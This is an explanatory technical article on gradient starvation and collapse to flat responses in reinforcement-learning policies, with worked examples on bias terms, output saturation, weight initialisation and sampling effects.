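# Why reinforcement-learning policies stop responding to an input they need: gradient starvation and collapse to a flat response

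## Policies, pathways and flat responses

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Sometimes training produces behaviour that no longer depends on an input the task requires. The part of the agent's network that processes that input then receives almost no signal to learn from.

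A user named theo described a clear case of a flat response in *Off policy algorithms start doing the same action*, a thread on the discussion forum for Ray, a software library for large machine-learning jobs. The user was training an agent to drive in a racing simulator. At every step the agent received 385 numbers and returned two, each between −1 and +1. After about 50,000 steps, agents trained with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and APEX_DDPG) gave the same output constantly, usually at the end of the range. In a video clip the car drove at full throttle and full steering lock, whatever the simulator sent. Agents trained with two other algorithms, PPO and A2C, kept varying their actions, and after about 500,000 steps the car began to stay on the track. Nobody in the thread found the cause. Replies suggested untuned settings and programming errors, such as observations shifted by one time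 step, either of which could produce the constant output.

PPO can also produce a flat response. Viktor_Todosijevic reported a PPO agent with 309 inputs and 103 outputs in *Policy outputs the same thing for any state*, a post on the forum for PyTorch, another machine-learning library. The agent's actions varied slightly during training, but in validation it produced exactly the same 103 numbers every time. The slight variation may have been noise around a fixed output, since training code commonly adds random variation to the actions and validation code commonly switches it off.

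### The parts of a policy and how they learn

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop in which a policy turns the agent's internal state into an action, and the environment returns an observation that updates the state. For the racing agent, the observation is the list of 385 numbers and the policy is the network that turns them into throttle and steering. The reward is a number that scores each step, for instance by the distance covered along the road. Many policies choose actions at random with learned probabilities, so a policy is usually written as πθ(a | s), the probability of action a in state s given the network's parameters θ.

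The advantage of an action measures how much better it turns out than the policy's average in the same situation. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s onward under the policy, and Q(s, a) the expected total if the policy first takes action a. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the policy earns 10 on average from the entry to a bend onward, and 12 on average when it brakes there, braking has an advantage of +2. The exact values are unknown during training, so algorithms estimate them. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm covered in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracts a baseline from the reward collected after the action.

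The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters so that expected reward rises. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give several equivalent forms, of which this one uses the advantage:

g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The policy acts, and at each step t we find the change in θ that would make the action just taken more probable in that state. We multiply that change by the action's advantage, add up the results over the steps, and average over many attempts. Actions that did better than average become more likely, and actions that did worse become less likely. A step contributes nothing if either the change or the advantage is zero.

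*Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) gives a small example in which a simulated worker chooses high or low effort. One parameter, θ, sets the probability of high effort through the sigmoid function, σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 both choices are equally likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is +1/2 for high effort and −1/2 for low effort. Averaging over the two choices gives an expected update of ¼[Q(high) − Q(low)], so θ moves toward the choice with the higher expected return, Q. Subtracting the average value V from both Q values leaves this update unchanged, which is why an algorithm can use advantages in place of raw returns.

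A policy with only that one parameter would work equally hard in every situation. To respond to pain, for example, it also needs parameters that connect a pain signal to the output. The *pathway* of an input, or group of inputs, is the set of parameters through which it can influence the action. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) describes a maze-solving agent in which the goal's pathway is easy to see. An encoder compresses the goal and the current state into a short code, and a decoder chooses an action from the code and the state. The goal can influence the action only through the code, so if the code carries no information about the goal, the action carries none either.

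A *head* is a part of a network that outputs one quantity. In a larger simulation by Maass and Janzen, which models a bricklayer's career, a share head divides the work among seven construction activities and an effort head sets how hard the bricklayer works. Both heads take their input from the same earlier layers, called the *trunk*. A *gate* is a learned multiplier that scales how much a pathway contributes. In a network that outputs f(state) + g × h(goal), g is the gate. When g is zero, the goal has no effect on the output, however well h processes it.

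### What makes a response flat

Let x be one input and u everything else the policy receives. The policy has a flat response to x when its behaviour stays the same as x changes and u stays fixed. It may still react strongly to u.

A response can be defined as flat when its sensitivity to x, ∂π(a | x, u)/∂x, is zero for every action a over the whole range of x. For an input with separate values, such as the colour of a traffic light, π(a | x, u) must be the same for every colour.

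The other way uses mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The response is flat when I(A; X | U) = 0: an observer who already knows u could not predict the action any better by learning x. Goyal and colleagues show what this quantity amounts to when the input is a goal G and the rest is the state S:

I(A; G | S) = E[ D( π(A | S, G) ‖ π₀(A | S) ) ]

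Here π₀ is a "default" policy, the average of the agent's action probabilities over all the goals it might have had. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they match. Zero mutual information therefore means that the agent follows the default policy exactly for every goal it meets.

A policy whose action probabilities are the same for every value of x is flat by both measures, but in practice the measures can disagree. For example, a car might brake fully whenever an obstacle is closer than five metres and otherwise not brake at all. The derivative of its braking with respect to distance is zero at almost every distance, so checking the derivative at a few points can miss the response. Mutual information can reveal the change at five metres, but only if the data include obstacles that close. If the data cover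 too narrow a range to include any, the estimate is zero even though the car would brake for a closer obstacle.

### Why entropy does not reveal the fault

Researchers often monitor entropy, a measure of randomness, to check that a policy has not become rigid. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, explain why this check misses flat responses. They study language-model agents, which write out reasoning before they act. With X for the context the model receives and Z for the reasoning it writes, a standard identity holds:

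H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The left side is the total variety of the reasoning across all contexts. It is the sum of I(X;Z), the part that depends on the context, and H(Z|X), the variety that remains within a single context. H(Z|X) can therefore stay high while I(X;Z) falls to zero. The same identity holds for actions.

Suppose, for example, that an agent sees one of four equally common contexts, picks one of four actions, and earns a reward of 1 if the action matches the context and 0 otherwise. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) also uses problems of this type. Entropy and information are in bits.

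| Policy | Entropy within a context | Mutual information | Total entropy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the matching action | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The matching action or the next one along, half the time each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Any action at random | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Entropy within a context, which training logs usually approximate, is zero for both the perfect policy and the policy that always plays action 1. It is highest for the random policy, which ignores the context. Total entropy doesn't distinguish the perfect policy from the random one, since it is 2 bits for both. Mutual information is zero for both flat policies (the random one and the one that always plays action 1) and positive for the other two.

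Wang and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for the language-model version of the random row, in which reasoning varies in wording but no longer depends on the prompt. In their experiments, an estimate of mutual information had a modest rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse performance.

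### When ignoring an input is correct

Zero mutual information is not necessarily a fault. Goyal and colleagues penalised their agents for depending on the goal, and the agents became better at new mazes. After training on two-room mazes, a penalised agent learned to solve nearly all mazes with ten small rooms, while a standard agent solved fewer than half. Their example of a T-shaped maze suggests why. The agent should go forward along the stem whichever arm holds the goal, so the goal matters only at the junction. It can correctly ignore the goal until then, but if it ignores the goal at the junction and each arm is equally likely, it will be wrong about half the time.

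What separates the stem from the junction is whether the best action changes with the input. Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, develops this idea under the name *relative ignorability*, for agents that cannot observe part of the state. Write o for the observed part, and m₁ and m₂ for any two values of the missing part. For decisions, the missing part is ignorable when

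argmaxₐ Q(o, m₁, a) = argmaxₐ Q(o, m₂, a)

that is, when the action with the highest value is the same in both cases. Bleile's example is a doctor who chooses between chemotherapy and immunotherapy without knowing a patient's genetic markers. If the markers change how fast the disease progresses but not how it responds to treatment, the doctor can ignore them. If a mutation makes immunotherapy the better choice, two patients with identical symptoms need different treatments and the doctor cannot.

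Bleile's formal definition differs slightly in that it requires the expected value of an estimate to stay the same when the missing part is removed. One condition can hold without the other. For example, a marker that worsens every outcome by the same amount changes the estimated values but not their ranking, which is what matters for judging a policy.

Bleile also ran a simulation on a two-by-two grid. The agent observed its position but not a hidden "mode", and it learned by Q-learning, which estimates action values directly instead of following a policy gradient. The average return was 9.79 when the mode had no effect on movement. It fell to 7.06, about 72 percent of that, when one of the modes reversed the effect of every action. This gives an idea of how much return an agent can lose by ignoring a relevant input, although this agent never received the mode, so it differs from a network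 that receives an input and fails to use it. An engineer who watched only the return could easily mistake the shortfall for ordinary imperfection.

A flat response therefore counts as a failure only where the best action depends on the input, in situations the agent actually meets.

### Two meanings of "gradient starvation"

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, which studied supervised classification. They found that a network learns the most frequent features in its data first, and that this hinders it from learning rarer features that are just as informative. Once the frequent features have brought the error close to zero, little error remains from which to learn the rare ones.

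Work on language models has since used the term "gradient starvation" for a different problem. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, every answer in an all-correct or all-wrong group has an advantage of zero, so the prompt yields no reward gradient. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the chance of such a group of size G is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 32 percent for p = 0.25 and G = 4. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four in one training run on school mathematics problems, and 69 percent of the groups had equal rewards. The rate was so high because the model solved many problems nearly always or nearly never.

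In *gradient starvation*, used here in its 2018 sense, one feature starves another of gradient because it already does a task for which both are useful. When every attempt in a group at one prompt earns the same reward, every pathway loses its reward gradient on that prompt, even without competition between features. Such a group is a *zero-advantage group*.

### Plateaus, saddle points and attractors

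A *plateau* is a region where learning is very slow but would eventually continue under exact gradients. A *saddle point* is a point where the exact gradient is zero but some small change to the policy would still improve it. Plateaus often lie near saddle points. An *attractor* is a solution that training moves toward and does not leave under the updates actually used.

Schaul and colleagues work out the exact learning dynamics for two contexts and two actions, in a network where both contexts share a bias term. The optimum is the only attractor. The two saddle points are flat responses, policies that play the same action in both contexts, and learning almost stops near them. When the policy succeeds with probability J in one context and 1 − J in the other, its total performance improves at a rate of 2J²(1 − J)², which is about 640 times slower at J = 0.01 than at J = 0.5.

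Those results assume exact gradients, but real training estimates the gradient from sampled actions, which can change the outcome. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that two variants of policy gradient can fail to reach the best policy when they learn from sampled actions, while the plain softmax version reaches it with probability one. Whether a poor policy is an attractor therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

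The bricklayer simulation of Maass and Janzen has an attractor of this practical kind. In eight of ten runs, the effort head reached maximum effort for the start of the career within the first 10,000 training steps, about 1 percent of training. All eight ended with nearly the same poor schedule. The bricklayer's effort fell from the maximum to 0.22 by age 60, so the policy had settled but still varied with age.

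## How the gradient reaches one pathway, and where it can vanish

In the bricklayer simulation of Maass and Janzen, most runs settled on maximum effort within the first 1 percent of training. Settling that early can cut off an input before the network has learned to use it. A small example shows how, with numbers that can be checked by hand.

A policy receives one input, x, which equals +1 in 80 percent of cases and −1 in the other 20 percent. It chooses action +1 or action −1, and earns 1 if the action matches x and 0 otherwise. It chooses +1 with probability σ(z), where

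z = b + v·w·x

The *bias term* b shifts the output by the same amount whatever the input. The weights w and v multiply the input x in turn, forming its pathway to the output. Training starts from b = 0 and v = w = 0.01, where the policy picks each action about half the time and earns about 0.5. Always choosing +1 would earn 0.8, and matching x would earn 1.

### Four factors

Write h for the pathway's output (here w·x) and φ for the weights inside the pathway (here w). By the chain rule, the gradient of the expected reward J with respect to φ is an average, over the inputs and actions that occur in training, of a product of four factors:

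∂J/∂φ = E[ A · (∂log π/∂z) · (∂z/∂h) · (∂h/∂φ) ]

Because the factors multiply, one factor near zero is enough to stop the pathway from learning.

| Factor | Value in the example | Near zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, A | The reward minus the policy's average for that x | Every action the policy tries earns about the same |
| Slope of the output, ∂log π/∂z | 1 − σ(z) after action +1, −σ(z) after action −1 | The policy almost always takes the same action |
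| Connection from pathway to output, ∂z/∂h | v | The output weight or gate is close to zero |
| Pathway's sensitivity to its own weights, ∂h/∂φ | x | The input is close to zero, or the units that process it are inactive |

The slope is close to 1 in size after a rare action, but such actions contribute little to the average gradient because they seldom occur. Averaging over both actions combines the first two factors into σ′(z)·[Q(+1) − Q(−1)], where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). σ′(z) is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely and falls toward zero as the probability of either action approaches 1.

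In the example, action +1 pays 1 more than action −1 when x = +1 and 1 less when x = −1, so the difference in Q is simply x. The two gradients are then

∂J/∂b = E[x·σ′(z)]  and  ∂J/∂w = v·E[x·x·σ′(z)] = v·E[σ′(z)]

At the start, σ′(z) is about 0.25 for both inputs. The bias gradient is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15, and the gradient on w is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, which is 60 times smaller. It is smaller only because of the factor v = 0.01. Without v, the gradient on w would be 0.25, larger than the bias gradient, because x·x is 1 in every case, while the two kinds of case partly cancel in the bias gradient.

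### What makes each factor small

The advantage is exactly zero in the zero-advantage groups that Nie and colleagues counted, but it can stall learning well before that. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the gradient that a language model receives from a single prompt:

size of gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3)

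Here L is the length of the output and γ is the greatest sensitivity of the network's output scores to its weights. If all the answers the model is likely to give earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is nearly zero, even when a much better answer exists. Three of the seven text-generation datasets examined contained many prompts of this kind, and reinforcement learning barely raised the reward on them. In controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause, learning could still be extremely slow.

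The problem grows quickly when one reward depends on many decisions. *RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner with a single layer of weights that makes T two-way decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are right. At first each decision is right half the time, and the learning signal includes a factor of (1/2)^(T−1), which is 1/2,048 for T = 12. The learning curve starts with a plateau that lengthens with T, but the same learner has no plateau when it trains on labelled answers. A penalty for failure shortens the plateau, but a large penalty can cause training to settle on a poor solution.

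The slope shrinks as the policy becomes certain, and it scales every gradient that passes through the output, including those from corrections meant to prevent collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines language models that lose points for wrong answers and may decline to answer. Training often includes a penalty that pulls the model back toward its starting version. When the model declines every question, the slope falls to zero, and because it multiplies both the reward gradient and the penalty's gradient, both vanish. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both gradients measured zero at that point, on questions the model could still solve.

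A weak connection slows learning. For a single product c = v·w, gradient ascent on v and w changes c at the rate (v² + w²)·∂J/∂c, whereas gradient ascent on c would change it at the rate ∂J/∂c. With v = w = 0.01, the multiplier v² + w² is 0.0002, so the pathway at first learns 5,000 times more slowly than a direct weight would.

*Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) derives a multiplier of this type for a neural network that steers a simple linear system. The multiplier depends on the individual weights and not only on the policy they produce, so two networks with the same policy can learn at different speeds. The paper also shows that products of weights do not always cause a plateau. In a wide network many small products add up, and with suitable random starting weights the network converges quickly to the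 best controller with high probability. The proof assumes exact gradients and a starting controller that already keeps the system stable.

The same network illustrates the fourth factor. Each of its neurons outputs max(0, w·x), so a neuron with a positive w outputs zero for every negative x, and its weights receive no gradient from those inputs. In the worked example, the fourth factor is never small because x is always +1 or −1.

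### The policy learns a constant action first

*Gradient flow* is an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Time in gradient flow corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

While v·w is still tiny, z is close to b for both inputs. The weights v and w start equal and stay equal, and the equations of gradient flow become

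db/dt = 0.6·σ′(b)  and  dv/dt = v·σ′(b)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dv/db = v/0.6. With v₀ as the starting value of both weights, the solution is

v·w = v₀²·e^(b/0.3)

Integrating the first equation gives the time at which the bias reaches b:

t = (2b + e^b − e^(−b)) / 0.6

The product v·w grows about 28-fold each time the bias b rises by 1. But once b is large, each further rise of 1 takes roughly 2.7 times as long as the one before, because increasing b flattens the slope that both b and the pathway depend on. Meanwhile, the policy approaches the constant action +1, which is worth 0.8.

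The policy answers x = −1 correctly more than half the time once v·w exceeds b, because z is then negative for that input. According to the formulas, v·w reaches b at time 47, when b ≈ 3.1. If v and w start at 0.0001 instead, v·w reaches b at time 740, when b ≈ 6.1. With that bias and no contribution from the pathway, the policy would choose the rarer action with probability 0.0023, or an average of about 0.15 times per batch of 64.

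These values are approximations, because the formulas ignore the effect of v·w on b. As the product grows, the policy becomes more certain at x = +1 and less certain at x = −1, so the case x = −1 pulls harder on the bias and eventually lowers it. A numerical solution of the full equations includes this effect:

| | Start at v = w = 0.01 | Start at v = w = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula: bias when v·w overtakes it | 3.1 | 6.1 |
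| Simple formula: time when this happens | 47 | 740 |
| Full equations: highest bias | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Full equations: time of highest bias | 35 | 400 |
| Full equations: time when v·w overtakes the bias | 44 | 510 |
| Full equations: lowest probability of the right action at x = −1 | 12% | 0.8% |

The simple formula estimates the escape time closely for the larger starting weights but overestimates it by almost half for the smaller ones. In both calculations the policy escapes, but smaller starting weights make the plateau much longer. Under the full equations, starting weights 100 times smaller make the escape take about 12 times as long.

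The imbalance between the two inputs causes most of this sensitivity. If x were +1 and −1 equally often, the bias would receive no net gradient, and the slope would stay near 0.25 while the pathway was weak. The product v·w would then reach 1 at about time 19 from the larger start and 37 from the smaller one, so the weaker pathway would take only about twice as long.

The times also assume plain gradient ascent. The optimiser Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. The gradient on w is small mainly because it is multiplied by a small v, and Adam would largely cancel that effect. If b, v and w all moved at the same speed, v·w would overtake b when both were near 1. Adam does not help when the gradient is small because one prompt's rewards hardly vary. Razin and colleagues point out that Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch,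 so such a prompt still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Their experiments used Adam and still showed the problem.

### Why labelled data would shorten the plateau

Networks trained on labelled answers also tend to learn a constant response first. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues proved this for linear networks with bias terms, under certain symmetry conditions on the data (*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, 2024). Early in training, such a network outputs roughly the average of the correct answers, whatever the input.

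They also give formulas that show the effect of a second layer. Let s be the strength of the relation between an input feature and the answer, τ a time constant, and a₀ the small initial strength of the network's response. For inputs of unit variance:

one layer, starting from zero: response = s·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

two layers: response = s / (1 − (1 − s/a₀)·e^(−2st/τ))

The one-layer response starts to grow immediately, while the two-layer response stays near zero until about t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀) and then rises steeply. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes the same pattern in deeper linear networks that start near zero, where the error stays almost flat for long stretches between sudden drops. The delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/a₀, so each halving of the starting response adds the same amount of time.

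Reinforcement learning can make this modest delay much longer. Schaul and colleagues attribute the difference to an extra factor of J, the probability of success in a given context. The gradient for that context scales with 1 − J under supervised learning but with J(1 − J) under the policy gradient, because the agent has to choose the right action before it can earn a reward for it. When the policy almost always fails in a context, the policy gradient there is therefore close to zero, even though supervised learning would produce a strong gradient.

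In the worked example, with labels, the bias would stop rising near 1.4, where the policy chooses +1 in 80 percent of cases, matching the frequency of the inputs. The pathway's weights would keep growing by 32 percent per unit of time. If we ignore the pathway's effect on the bias, v would reach 1 at about time 12 if it started at 0.01, and at about time 26 if it started at 0.0001.

### How sampling turns the plateau into a trap

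Gradient flow gives every action its exact weight, even one with a probability of 0.8 percent, whereas real training uses only the actions it samples. In the example with starting weights of 0.0001, the right action at x = −1 becomes so rare that a batch of 64 contains it 0.1 times on average. With starting weights of 0.01, the average is 1.5, so most batches still contain it at least once.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give a formula for the risk of missing such an action. Let μ be the probability that a sample is correct and τ the probability that it belongs to some rare correct type. In a group of N samples, the probability that the rewards differ, so that the policy updates, but the rare type is absent is

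(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

They apply the formula to groups of answers to one prompt, but it also holds for a mixed batch of independent samples. At the low point of the example, μ is about 0.8 and τ is 0.2 × 0.0083, or about 0.0017. For N = 64 the formula gives 0.90, so about nine batches in ten update the policy without any correct choice at x = −1.

An action can also become less likely when the policy fails to sample it. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes the policy concentrated on the correct actions it had sampled, and many other correct actions lost probability. Very small and very large groups preserved more of the correct actions, because very small groups often produced no update and very large ones sampled nearly every action.

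Sampling does not by itself make the plateau permanent, because the average of many sampled gradients still equals the exact one. Whether the plateau becomes permanent depends on how strongly the algorithm changes the policy after each sample. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* compares two updates in a setting with one situation and positive rewards. When the policy samples an action with probability π and reward r, the plain softmax update raises that action's score by an amount proportional to r(1 − π), which shrinks as the action becomes certain. The *natural* policy gradient, an update that corrects for the shape of the space of policies, raises the score by an amount proportional to r/π and leaves the other scores alone. Each sample makes the same action more likely to be sampled again, and the step does not fade as π approaches 1. The natural update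 is therefore one of the two variants that the paper proves can miss the best policy.

This is relevant to practice because researchers often describe PPO as approximating the natural gradient. However, the proof does not cover neural networks or PPO's clipping, which limits the size of each update.

A run can also end before the policy escapes. Geodesic, an AI-alignment research group, simulated a choice between a behaviour that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and another that always succeeds. Under exact gradients, the policy eventually learned the better behaviour from any starting policy that gave it some probability. With small samples, runs from the same starting policy produced widely different policies after a fixed number of steps, depending on which actions were sampled early on.

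Results from supervised learning suggest that noise alone does not keep a policy stuck on a plateau. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that sampling noise does not fundamentally change how linear networks move from one plateau to the next. In their setting, the network receives labels regardless of its outputs, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy that stops choosing an action also stops collecting the data that would show that action's value. In practice, the policy then stays on the plateau if the learning rate falls, exploration ends or training stops before it collects enough of those data.

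### When both weights start at zero

If v and w are both exactly zero, the pathway never learns. The gradient on each contains the other as a factor, so both gradients are zero for every sample. A larger batch, a noisier batch or a different reward therefore does not help. Adam does not help either, because it only rescales the gradients.

With b held fixed, this point is an exact saddle. Moving v and w slightly in the same direction makes their product positive and improves the policy, while moving them in opposite directions makes the policy worse. The bias b still has a gradient, so training keeps raising b and the reward approaches 0.8.

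Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method for fine-tuning language models, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A. The product should start at zero so that training begins from the original model. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) notes that no learning occurs if both matrices start at zero, so one of them should start with non-zero values. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) rejects setting both to zero for the same reason, even though doing so would satisfy its condition for stable training. The usual choice is to set B to zero and fill A with random numbers.

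The same remedy works in the example. With v = 0 and w = 0.01, the gradient on v is 0.0025, so v starts to move and w soon follows. If v = 0.01 and w = −0.01, their product has the wrong sign, and gradient flow shrinks both weights toward the saddle at zero. If their sizes differ slightly, the policy passes close to the saddle and escapes after a longer delay.

A single direct weight would have avoided all of this. Suppose that z = b + c·x, with b and c both starting at zero. The gradient on c is 0.25 from the first step, larger than the bias gradient of 0.15. The probability of the right action at x = −1 depends on c − b, which starts at zero and only increases:

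d(c − b)/dt = 0.4·σ′(c − b)

By about time 33, the policy answers x = −1 correctly 90 percent of the time, while the version that starts with v = w = 0.01 does so only about 15 percent of the time. Both versions can represent the same policies, so the difference comes entirely from how the gradient reaches the input.

### A bias term that overpowers the input

A bias term can still dominate a direct weight if the bias receives gradient from many more situations. A user of the Ray forum described such a case in *Dealing with very imbalanced rewards in most of state space*. The task had 24 states and two actions. Action 1 was right in 18 states and action 2 in the other six. Agents trained with a basic policy gradient, PPO or DQN never learned to act correctly in those six.

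The user then simplified the policy to a single linear layer with a separate weight for each state, but it still failed. According to the user, the bias received so many gradients toward action 1 that it quickly overpowered the weights of individual states. When the user removed the bias, the policy worked.

The four factors support this explanation. Suppose the states are equally common, the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and the policy starts with a probability of 0.5 for each action. The weight of one state receives a gradient of 0.25/24, or about 0.01, because that state occurs in one case out of 24. The bias receives 0.25 × (18/24 − 6/24) = 0.125, which is 12 times as much. In the six minority states, the policy therefore moves toward the wrong action at first, even though each state's own weight moves the right way. None of the four factors is zero for those weights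 at the start, but the bias then reduces the slope for them. Exact gradients would eventually correct the error, so sampling or the length of the runs probably also contributed to the reported failure.

A reply in the thread recommended an algorithm that uses advantages. That could reduce noise, but it would not change the expected gradient, so the bias would still receive the larger share. PPO, which had already failed, normally uses advantages. The user planned to try the suggestion, but the thread ends without a result.

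Removing a shared parameter had similar results in two other studies. In the two-context problem of Schaul and colleagues, the shared bias makes the gradients of the two contexts partly oppose each other. Removing the bias eliminates this opposition and makes training much less likely to plateau. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies language models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer. With N training problems, a parameter specific to one problem receives 1/N of the training signal, while a shared one, such as an output bias, receives the signal from all of them. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse to one answer, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

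Removing the bias works only if nothing else in the network acts like one. The user in the Ray thread noted that this fix required a separate weight for every state, which rules out generalising between states. Rubruck and colleagues trained image classifiers without bias terms on handwritten digits, and the classifiers still learned the constant response first. The images share features that are present in nearly every input, so those features act like a bias. When the researchers placed each class of digit in a separate part of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped, the early constant response disappeared.

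## Outputs that saturate before the input is learned

An output is *saturated* when it is so close to its limit that changes to its inputs barely move it. If one action earns more on average, a policy can saturate within a few updates, long before the network has learned which situations call for a different action. The gradient through the saturated output is then close to zero, so all the weights that feed it learn slowly, including those that could correct the mistake.

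Suppose a policy chooses action 1 with probability p = σ(z) and otherwise chooses action 2. At first action 1 earns more on average, so training raises z. Every gradient that passes through the output is scaled by the slope of σ, which is p(1 − p). This slope falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

Now let one input mark the situations in which action 2 earns 1 more than action 1. Even if those situations had a z of their own, exact gradients would need this much time to bring it back to zero:

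t = 2z + e^z − e^(−z)

This is 13 units of time from p = 0.9, 108 from p = 0.99 and 1,013 from p = 0.999. Sampling adds to the difficulty, because at p = 0.999 the policy tries action 2 only once in a thousand choices on average.

Continuous outputs can saturate too. If the training code clips a sampled effort level to the range 0 to 1, samples of 1.1 and 1.3 both count as 1 and earn the same reward. Once nearly all samples are above 1, the rewards no longer show whether less effort would be better.

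### An upper limit on the gradient

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, proved a limit on the gradient of a nearly certain policy. In their setting an attempt at a task ends in success, which earns 1, in a safe fallback such as declining to answer, which earns c (between 0 and 1), or in an error, which earns 0. If one of these outcomes has probability p, then

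size of gradient ≤ G(1 − p), with G = 2HB

Here H is the largest number of actions in an attempt, and B is the greatest sensitivity of any action's score to the network's weights.

The proof takes three steps. The gradient of one action's log-probability is the gradient of its own score minus a weighted average over all the scores, so its size is at most 2B. An attempt has at most H actions, which gives 2HB = G for the whole attempt. Now let g_S, g_F and g_E be the average log-probability gradients of attempts that end in success, fallback and error. Each outcome's probability changes at the rate p·g, and the three probabilities always add up to 1, so

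p_S g_S + p_F g_F + p_E g_E = 0

The gradient of the expected reward is p_S g_S + c p_F g_F. Using the identity to replace the fallback term gives (1 − c) p_S g_S − c p_E g_E, whose size is at most G(p_S + p_E) = G(1 − p_F). The same argument applies when success or error is nearly certain.

A model therefore receives at most a thousandth of G when it falls back 99.9 percent of the time. Razin and colleagues' limit, which depends on the spread of the rewards, is looser here because it shrinks only with the cube root of 1 − p, or to a tenth at p = 0.999.

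The new limit applies to outcomes, not single actions. A model could decline to answer in thousands of different wordings, with high entropy, and still have almost no gradient toward answering. The limit covers one task at a time, so other tasks on which the policy is still uncertain can change the weights they share with the saturated task.

### A simulated career that starts at maximum effort

Maass and Janzen's bricklayer simulation shows how early an output can reach its limit. It models a career in 49 yearly steps, from age 16 to 65. Of the seven activities, block-laying earns the most and does the most harm.

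Work adds to a damage score between 0 and 1, which lowers the reward only once it exceeds 0.3. Work also wears down the meniscus, a cushion of cartilage in the knee. The meniscus's condition starts at 1 and deteriorates faster below 0.6. The policy observes only a warning signal that rises with damage, not the damage score or the meniscus's condition. A career ends early if block-laying averages less than 15 percent of the work over five years.

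The study compares PPO, two versions of Dyna (which adds practice in a copy of the simulator), and dynamic programming, which works backward from the last year to find the best schedule.

| Method | Runs | Average age at end of career | Final condition of the meniscus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20 | 27.8 | not comparable |
| Dyna, with early endings switched off in training | 20 | 24.7 | not comparable |
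| The same, with the division of work fixed at its best values | 10 | 65 | 0.52 in eight runs |
| Dynamic programming | – | 65 | 0.79 |

The first two methods failed because the policy did too little block-laying. Fixing the division of work removed that problem and left only effort to learn. Eight of these ten runs reached maximum starting effort within the first 1 percent of training. The other two had starting efforts of 0.18 and 0.35 and preserved the meniscus better, with final values of 0.64 and 0.83 respectively.

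Maass and Janzen explain the early commitment with a simplified task that has two effort levels, e_H and e_L. The expected first update favours high effort if

e_H^β − e_L^β > 2(H − 1)·κ·ē·(e_H − e_L)

The left side is the immediate gain from working harder, and the right side is an upper limit on the reward lost to the extra damage over the remaining H − 1 years. Here κ is the damage per unit of effort and ē is the average of the two yearly rewards. With the bricklayer's values, the condition holds for careers of up to ten years.

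The proof does not cover the experiments, which used longer careers, but their results are consistent with it. Maass and Janzen trained policies on careers of 13, 20, 30 and 49 years and tested all of them over 49. At every training length, six to eight runs in ten ended with the same poor schedule and a final meniscus value of about 0.52. Longer careers contain more evidence of late damage, but training on them did not improve the outcome, which suggests that the policy settled on its schedule before that evidence affected it.

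To test this account, they set the bias of the effort head so that effort began near 0.2, the best sustained level. Four of ten runs escaped the poor schedule, compared with two of ten without the change. They had decided in advance that six or more escapes would confirm the account and three or fewer would refute it, so the result was inconclusive. A difference this small could also easily arise by chance.

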